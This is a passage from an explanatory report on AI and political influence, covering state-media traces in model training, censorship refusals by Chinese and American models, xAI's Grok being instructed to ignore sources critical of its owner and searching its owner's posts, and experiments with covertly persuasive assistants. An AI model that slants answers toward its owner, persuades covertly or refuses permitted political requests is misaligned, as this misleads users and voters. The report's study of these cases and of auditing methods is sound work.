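The victory was incomplete because Meta's older advertising terms remain in force. Southern's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) notes that these terms let the company collect material from advertisers' websites, including for training. A newspaper that advertises on Facebook to attract subscribers may therefore have already agreed to much of what it opposed in October. The Norwegian publishers also want Meta to promise not to make them less visible if they refuse future terms, which shows how much they still depend on the company.

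### How some newsrooms stay independent

A newspaper with enough loyal subscribers depends less on Google. If only $1 million of the example newspaper's income depended on visits, instead of $3 million, overviews would cost it $96,000 a year, or about the cost of one reporter. It could also refuse a licence or a supplier more easily. Getting enough subscribers is much harder for a local newspaper in a poor area, where few people can afford a subscription, and even a successful newspaper has to find new subscribers somewhere.

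AI also makes some journalism cheaper. Simon's interviewees described savings from automatic transcription, data analysis and paywalls that adjust to each reader. A data manager at a British news organisation was happy to use another company's technology as long as the price was right and suppliers competed. Simon also says machine learning made investigations like the Pandora Papers possible, which exposed the offshore finances of wealthy people. A newsroom that refused to use any supplier's AI might gain independence but uncover less.

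After losing 3.6 reporters, the newspaper in the example has 21.4 left. To do the work of 25, each would have to produce

25 ÷ 21.4 − 1 = 17%

more than before. That seems achievable for reporters who spend much of the week transcribing interviews and searching documents. It is less likely for those who spend it persuading frightened officials to talk.

Managers decide how to use the time saved. Simon warns in the report for Columbia Journalism Review that they may fill it with new demands instead of better reporting. If the newspaper's reporters used the extra 17% to rewrite other people's stories, it would publish as much as before, but a civil servant with an audit to share would have fewer reporters to call.

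## Audits of whose views AI systems repeat

Even if reporters publish the story about the transport minister, an AI assistant may tell it the way the minister would like. This can happen in three ways. The model may have learned from text that a government wrote or approved. Its developer, or another company that runs it, may have trained or instructed it to avoid the subject. Or the assistant may search the web and draw on the government's own outlets.

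How hard a slant is to undo depends on how it got into the system. A company can delete an instruction in minutes and change its choice of sources almost as quickly. A slant that comes from years of official text on the web is harder to remove, because nobody put it in the model on purpose and the developer may not know it is there.

### What models learn from state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace a government's words into AI systems. It contains six studies, five of them about China.

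The researchers began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that followed a government script, and the rest came from an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with the state's articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the subject.

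The collection contained 41 times as many documents with the state's wording as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts the state's wording wherever it appears but Wikipedia's only on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. Only 12% of the documents with the state's wording came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded every official site would still collect most of these documents.

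AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave the models the first ten words and counted how often they reproduced the rest almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3 to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included the state's text, though this does not show that the text affected their answers.

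The third study tested whether training on scripted news could make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. It used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers gave copies of it extra training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on general Chinese web text. They then asked each copy 144 political questions in Chinese, and another AI model judged whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original Llama's. If the extra training made no difference, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time.

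All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on general web text still described China as an autocracy, while the copy trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

The extra text caused this result, because the copies differed in nothing else. But the size of the effect in Llama is a poor guide to its size in ChatGPT or Claude, because the scripted articles came last in Llama's training, and later text tends to influence a model more. Llama's training data also included little other Chinese text to offset the articles.

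### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China, but in only 52.8% of those about other subjects. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study used questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party and found similar results.

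These comparisons prove that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do.

The sixth study helps with this problem by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, questions in the national language tended to produce more favourable answers about the country's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. Where the press was freest, using the national language made little difference or produced slightly less favourable answers. People in those countries are presumably patriotic too, so patriotism alone is a weak explanation for the difference.

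This is still only a correlation. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer, and may have more varied text online. If a model's training data contains very little Turkmen, much of that text may come from official sites. State control and a shortage of other text would then have the same effect, and comparing countries cannot easily separate them. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That seems reasonable for China, where they have an experiment, but less certain for the other countries.

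The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared, companies had retired most of the models in it. The authors therefore repeated the work with newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and recent versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The results held, this time across 38 countries, and the newer models completed the state media's phrases much more often than the old ones had. The authors have no evidence that any government set out to influence these models, but they expect governments to try.

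### China's rules and the models made under them

China's government also regulates models directly. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had done so, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank.

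According to CEIAS, a developer registering a model submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. But the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so their safest course is to make the model refuse anything close to a sensitive subject.

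Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly on subjects the government censors. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of them, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 3%.

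The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, 8 to 22% of the time compared with 6 to 10% for OpenAI's models. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. People who hadn't already heard of Liu might not notice the mistake. Errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals are, since the two ranges overlap and a model can also be wrong because it knows little about a subject.

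Pan and Xu checked several other explanations. Switching from Chinese to English changed the refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese to an American model, so Chinese training text cannot explain the whole gap. The gap also shrank on the 30 least sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules, refused least, but it also had academic origins. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

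Seven of the nine models date from 2023, but newer tests have found similar results. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They wrote three versions of each request, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government.

| Share of requests refused, in English | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
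| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution cannot explain the differences within each row, because the same models received otherwise identical requests. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offered a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in a Chinese one. The American models were also more careful about China, though by a much smaller margin, and China's registration test does not explain their extra caution.

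The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. The refusals included requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media, where officials tolerate some criticism but suppress anything that could bring people together. The models were stricter about criticism, refusing 42% of requests for plain criticism of a government. When the researchers asked three of these models to sort such requests instead of fulfilling them, the models nearly always classified plain criticism as not involving organising, so the refusals do not come from an inability to tell the difference.

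Counting only refusals misses some of the censorship. When Liu and colleagues made political requests in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with only 2% in English.

CEIAS found that Chinese models sometimes evade questions about other countries by talking about China instead. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models about 40 topics in each of 37 countries and territories. Kimi's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. These figures are rough because an AI model did the scoring, each question ran only once, and the service CEIAS used to reach the models may have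 added its own instructions.

A restriction can be built into the model or into the service around it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 requests involving claims critical of China before they reached its newer model, Kimi K3. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids that kind of block. Restrictions inside the model are more persistent. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to other models trained on its answers. Developers outside China could therefore pass on Chinese restrictions without knowing it, although a company that looks for them can remove them, as Perplexity did in its uncensored version of DeepSeek.

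### American models and other countries' censorship

Some American models avoid criticising governments that have no authority over them. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about the five places that do not. The board sent the requests from Australia, where those countries' laws against such criticism did not apply.

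Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and none, respectively. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group, so a developer can evidently build a model without this pattern of refusals.

Safety training is a plausible cause. Developers teach models not to help with things that could get someone hurt or arrested, and a flyer attacking the king of Thailand could do that. Another of the board's results fits this explanation. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places. They often advised against protest in the restrictive countries, but usually because it was dangerous, and they did not repeat those governments' praise of themselves.

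Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four free countries. Legal risk does not explain the difference, because people in Taiwan can criticise their leaders freely. The refusals may reflect Beijing's sensitivity about Taiwan, or the model may refuse more often on any subject that involves a serious conflict.

Some models refused to produce a flyer about Xi, citing a general rule against criticising named leaders, but then produced one about Donald Trump. The board warns that models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable, and says it cannot tell from the answers whether the cause is training data, safety training or a deliberate restriction.

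### How the changes to Grok came to light

The best-known cases of an AI company changing what its assistant tells people involve Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for its assistant, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction was visible because Grok displayed its reasoning. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

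In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to its software had steered Grok towards a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July it instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI deleted the instruction and apologised.

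That month users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before it answered questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, when people asked Grok for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or the company had said to match their views. If that is right, an assistant can come to favour its owner without anyone ordering it to.

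xAI fixed each of these problems within days, so the Grok cases are evidence against permanence as far as instructions go. They also show how few people need to be involved. In the February case, by the company's account, one employee could change what Grok told all its users about its owner.

### What the US government requires of the models it buys

The US government has tried to influence AI models through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when people ask for facts or analysis. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

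In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

These rules are much narrower than China's. They cover only what the government buys, so a company can still sell the public a model that fails them. But a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model, and officials who decide whether its answers are neutral gain some influence over them. The order also lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and test results. These disclosures would help outside auditors most if they were public.

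### Which sources assistants retrieve

An assistant that searches the web can repeat a government's account even if its training and instructions are neutral. Carragher and Carley tested this with Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions. For questions in a country's own language, they counted citations to that country's news outlets. The assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

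The ratio is easy to misread. The tools did not cite state outlets more than their popularity would predict. They cited them at 1.01 times their share of traffic, and comparable commercial outlets at only 0.61 times theirs:

1.01 ÷ 0.61 = 1.65

The difference therefore comes mostly from commercial outlets that the tools underuse. This may be because commercial publishers charge for their articles or block AI companies, while state outlets have government money and want as many readers as possible. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, which also makes their articles more likely to end up in training data. This can happen even if the people who build a search tool don't prefer state media.

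Russia and China account for 58% of the 2,961 citations in the test and for roughly nine in ten of the citations to state outlets. In China, the tools cited state outlets at 1.37 times their share of traffic and comparable commercial outlets at 0.59 times, a ratio of 2.3. In Russia, the figures were 0.78 and 0.64, a ratio of 1.2, so even the state outlets were cited less than their traffic would predict. In other countries, the numbers are too small to mean much. Ukraine's state outlets, for example, appear to receive 87 times their expected citations, but that figure is based on a single link. When each country is weighted equally, the preference for state media is no longer statistically significant, and Carragher and Carley warn that any statistical claim from this dataset is hard to defend.

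The language of the question has a clearer effect. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations when people asked in the country's own language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Some of the difference may be because people ask different things in different languages. Someone who writes in Russian may want the exact wording of a new Russian law, and a state news agency is a sensible source for that. A citation also does not show that the assistant adopted the outlet's view, since it could cite the outlet to contradict it.

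### How much depends on the questions

DeepSeek's refusal rate was about 36% on Pan and Xu's questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which covered a wider range of subjects, found DeepSeek's rate to be 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. These results can both be right, because Pan and Xu deliberately chose subjects that China censors. Their figure shows how often DeepSeek refuses questions on those subjects, not how often an ordinary user meets a refusal.

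Comparisons of whole groups of models are also fragile. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests more than other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests, but that could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. Their comparison of requests that differed only in place names gave a much firmer result. An audit of the minister's story could use the same method, asking about the same road contract but changing the minister's party or country.

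### Whether subtle interventions would escape notice

Users discovered the changes to Grok because Grok displayed the instruction, wrote about South Africa when someone had asked about something else, or praised Hitler on a public network. A well-written instruction to describe the minister's contract as "disputed" might never have attracted attention. The known cases are the ones that failed, so they are little help in estimating how many succeeded.

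The slant that Waight and colleagues found is the best evidence that users can miss a subtle one. It was present in widely used models by 2023, and few users would have noticed it, because people who ask a question in Chinese rarely ask it again in English to compare the answers. Nobody seems to have planned it, but a deliberate slant of the same size would have looked no different to users.

A more reassuring explanation is Peter's point that companies have only limited control over what their models produce. The answers about Australia turned into Chinese slogans apparently because companies could not confine a restriction to its intended subjects. Both explanations fit the evidence.

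Outsiders can detect a consistent slant fairly cheaply. Suppose an auditor asks n pairs of questions that are identical except for the minister's party, and a judge picks the kinder answer in each pair. Without a slant, each party should win about half. Chance will usually move the result by no more than about

100 ÷ √n percentage points

in either direction. With 100 pairs that is 10 points, enough to spot something as strong as the effect of scripted news on Llama but not a slant that favours one party 55% of the time. With 1,600 pairs the margin is 2.5 points, and the smaller slant would normally show up. Whether a slant that small would change anybody's mind is a separate question.

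Such a test could miss an omission aimed at particular people. If an assistant hid the story from only one user in 1,000, an auditor who tested 1,000 randomly chosen accounts would have a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

chance of including even one affected user. Most auditors do not test ordinary accounts at all. Both the Oversight Board and Pan and Xu used the interfaces that companies provide for software developers, which can behave differently from the public apps. When Pan and Xu tried some services by hand, they found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes erased a whole conversation after a sensitive question, which their main test could not record.

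Auditors also need to know what to ask. If no journalist has seen the ministry's audit, nobody outside the government can tell whether an answer leaves something out.

Finding the cause usually takes access that only the developer has. Waight and colleagues could test the effect of training because Meta had published Llama's files, but they could not run the same experiment on ChatGPT or Claude. Published system prompts would reveal an instruction like Grok's in February 2025, but not a slant from the training data. Regular tests can at least show when an assistant's answers changed, provided the tests began before the change. If answers about the minister shift a month before an election, an auditor with earlier answers on file can ask the company why.

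## Experiments on whether AI and algorithms shift political opinion

An assistant that calls the minister's road contract "disputed" can affect an election only if some voters believe it and vote differently. Audits cannot measure whether they do, so researchers have run experiments with feeds, chatbots and summaries. Their estimates range from no effect to a shift of more than 20 percentage points, and depend heavily on whether people came across politics during normal use of a product or researchers paid them to discuss it.

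### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social network X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default feed used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, working independently of X, paid nearly 5,000 active American users to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

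About three-quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning it off as well as on:

| Change in percentage points | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans care about, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
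| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain the changes in the last column, but not those in the middle one. On a scale that combined all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

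Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such loyalties may take much longer to change than views on current issues. The change in views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal ones 3% more common. It cut posts from news organisations by 58% and increased those from political activists by 27%. Some people who turned it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users' chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

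This is the best experimental evidence that a gatekeeper's influence can outlast its direct cause, but it has gaps. Nobody in the study turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing two groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in personality. Turning the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed a conservative account only from 8% to 12%, which may be too small a change to sustain the whole shift.

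The study also does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this effect. Earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the shift may be a by-product of promoting whatever gets the most attention. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one.

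### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. This changed the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms. But the researchers found no effect on users' political attitudes or on polarisation.

The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people turn an algorithm off, and doing so on X also had no effect. If someone has spent years following accounts that an algorithm recommended, those accounts will still fill a chronological feed. A null result could therefore mean either that the algorithm never influenced anyone or that it influenced people long before the experiment.

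Experiments in which people left Facebook give this explanation some support, because those who left lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. Leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may also not have favoured one side as X's did in 2023. If so, turning it on would have had little effect, just as turning it off did. Testing this would require an experiment that turns the algorithm on for Facebook users who had been without it.

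### Arguing with a chatbot

Chatbots can move opinion much further in a single conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

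The researchers also tested what made models more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. The training that developers do afterwards mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point, which is reassuring if you worry about secret personal profiles.

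The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most effective combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. With that combination, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lying did not seem to persuade people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The errors probably came from producing so many claims so quickly.

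A company does not need the largest models to make a persuasive chatbot. With some extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign group could therefore have its own, but it would still have to get voters to talk to it, while the big AI companies already have users.

People are harder to persuade about a choice they have considered for months. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The chatbot moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least 10 points. For comparison, political advertising changes less than one vote in a hundred, by a realistic estimate.

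According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 people took part in the presidential experiment, and results were similar in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

AI can now also persuade people better than skilled debaters can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose their issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The models lost this advantage when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, so it seems to come from how much information they can supply. People could barely tell which persuaders made more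 false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways this could concentrate power. Rich organisations could use the best models to outdo their rivals. And if every side uses the same few models, the developers could favour one side of a debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for. For example, a minister's critics would be at a disadvantage if the leading assistants wrote excellent speeches defending the road contract and weak ones attacking it.

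### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the presidential experiment. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

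If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The 1.9 points that remained suggest that most of a change in opinion fades quickly while a small part lasts much longer.

A news source can renew its influence every day, so fading matters less while the source is still in use. Suppose a slanted assistant pushes someone's opinion by one point each month, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. The total shift settles at

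1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.7 points

With a one-point push every week and the same rate of fading, the shift in opinion settles at about five points. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the tenth push works as well as the first. At that rate of fading, most of the shift would disappear within months if the assistant stopped pushing. A shift in opinion is therefore easier to reverse than the closure of a newspaper, unless the slant has also changed whom people follow and trust, as it may have on X.

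### Slant without an argument

A news summary can be biased without stating an explicit opinion. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues asked 1,912 Americans to read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia text, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had been prompted for an ordinary, liberal or conservative summary. All three kinds were factually accurate.

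After people read Wikipedia, their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.67 after the liberal summaries and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The ordinary summaries also moved it, to 3.57, although nobody had asked for a slant. These shifts are small, and the study covered two events and one model, but they came from summaries in which a fact-checker would have found no errors.

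AI summaries on search pages can have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health topics. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Support for related policies moved clearly only when the summary stressed harms.

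Both experiments used text that the researchers had chosen or asked for, and audits have found slant in models on the market. But AI summaries can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 American outlets across the political spectrum. A reader of a very partisan newspaper might get a more balanced account from the browser's summary than from the article, though the summary would still leave out anything the newspaper had not reported.

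### Eight weeks with a secretly biased assistant

The most realistic test so far of hidden AI persuasion found that it had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

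| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support if the policy were put to a vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The first of these shifts would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the second would move them to the 64th. The one-point change in the vote could easily be due to chance.

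The assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Rarity explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive an argument, and users who gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing mention is probably too weak to change many minds.

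Users of the altered assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to keep using it, than people who had the ordinary one. But their use did not fall during the experiment, so a company that altered its assistant this way might not lose users quickly.

A less cautious company could probably shift opinion more. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, kept the bias subtle and tested a single issue. They did not train the model to be persuasive or make it draw on biased sources. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm views, so the effect on a presidential race could be even smaller.

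### The case against large effects

Sceptics can first point out that people rarely talk to chatbots about politics. In late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Only about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. The people who do raise politics tend to be those who care most about it, and they are usually the hardest to persuade.

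This argument is weaker for social media. About half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, so users saw politics without asking for it. That could help explain why seven weeks of the feed had a larger effect than eight weeks of the biased assistant. An assistant that sent everyone a morning news briefing would, in this respect, be more like X's feed than like the chatbot Velez and colleagues tested.

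In a real campaign, people also hear from the other side. Suppose ten sources each push a voter's opinion by one point, and the effects add up. If each source is independently as likely to push left as right, the effects mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about three points (√10) in either direction. If all ten push the same way, the shift is ten points. Competition between biased sources can therefore protect people even if none is fair, but that protection disappears if one owner or government controls them all.

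People also resist sources they think are biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, which made them argue with it more and reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also reduces AI's persuasive effect.

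But nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after the partisan warning. Someone also has to give the warning, and people have to believe it. In a country with many news sources, an AI company's rivals and critics would be glad to warn people. This would be much harder if most people got their news from that company.

### When small effects matter

A slant can decide a close election without changing many minds. Suppose half of all voters use the same assistant, and its slant moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. In an election with 10 million votes, that is

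10 million × 0.5 × 0.01 = 50,000 voters

The gap between the candidates changes by twice as much, or 100,000 votes, because one loses each vote that the other gains. If only a tenth of voters used the assistant, the gap would change by 20,000.

A slant can also spread from one person to another. The Oxford Internet Institute describes simulations, based on data from real social networks, in which AI slightly changed individual posts. The changes accumulated and shifted opinion across the network. Real people may argue back or ignore such posts more than the simulated people did, so the simulations show only that this kind of spread is possible.

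### Why selected news differs from a debate

The chatbot experiments measured how people respond to an extra argument, which they can examine for weaknesses. We can infer little from them about the effect of never hearing a fact. If an assistant never mentions the audit of the road contract, even a very sceptical voter can't consider its evidence against the minister.

News also affects which subjects people think about. A chatbot may fail to convince someone that a minister is honest, but a feed full of crime stories can make corruption seem less urgent. In the X experiment, for example, turning on the algorithm changed people's priorities without changing their party.

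Over time, selected news could influence people either more or less than a debate does. Years of one-sided coverage might form the political loyalties that seven weeks on X did not change, especially in young people. But during those years, people could also hear a different account from someone they meet, or notice that prices are rising while the news reports that they are falling. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

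### The experiment nobody has run

In all these studies, people could still get news elsewhere. None of them made one system people's main source of news for several years. To test that, researchers might recruit volunteers in a few hundred towns and give them all the same assistant. In half the towns, chosen at random, the assistant would leave out certain true stories, such as ones about government contracts. Randomising by town would help because people tell their neighbours what they hear, as the students in Beijing told their roommates.

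The researchers would first measure whether people knew about the missing stories, and then whether they thought better of the officials involved and voted differently. If controlling how people get their news also controls what they believe, the two groups of towns should differ more on these measures each year. If sceptics are right, people in the affected towns would learn most of the important news from friends, television or their own experience, and the difference would stay small.

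No ethics board should allow this version of the experiment, since it would hide real wrongdoing from voters. A milder version could vary the share of local news or the number of sources, with the volunteers' consent, but researchers would learn less from it about deliberate control. An AI company could run the harsher version on its own users without telling anyone. Outside researchers have to rely on accidents, such as the gaps in Russian television coverage in 1999.

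A good experiment would also continue after the assistant resumed reporting everything. Researchers could then see how long people took to learn what they had missed, and whether their opinions of the minister changed once they knew.

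## The record of regulators and courts

Regulators and courts can make a company sell a business, share data or stop a practice without anyone first winning an election. In 2026 they tried several of these remedies on companies that distribute news. Their record is the best available evidence on whether the law can still correct concentration.

### The Paramount merger

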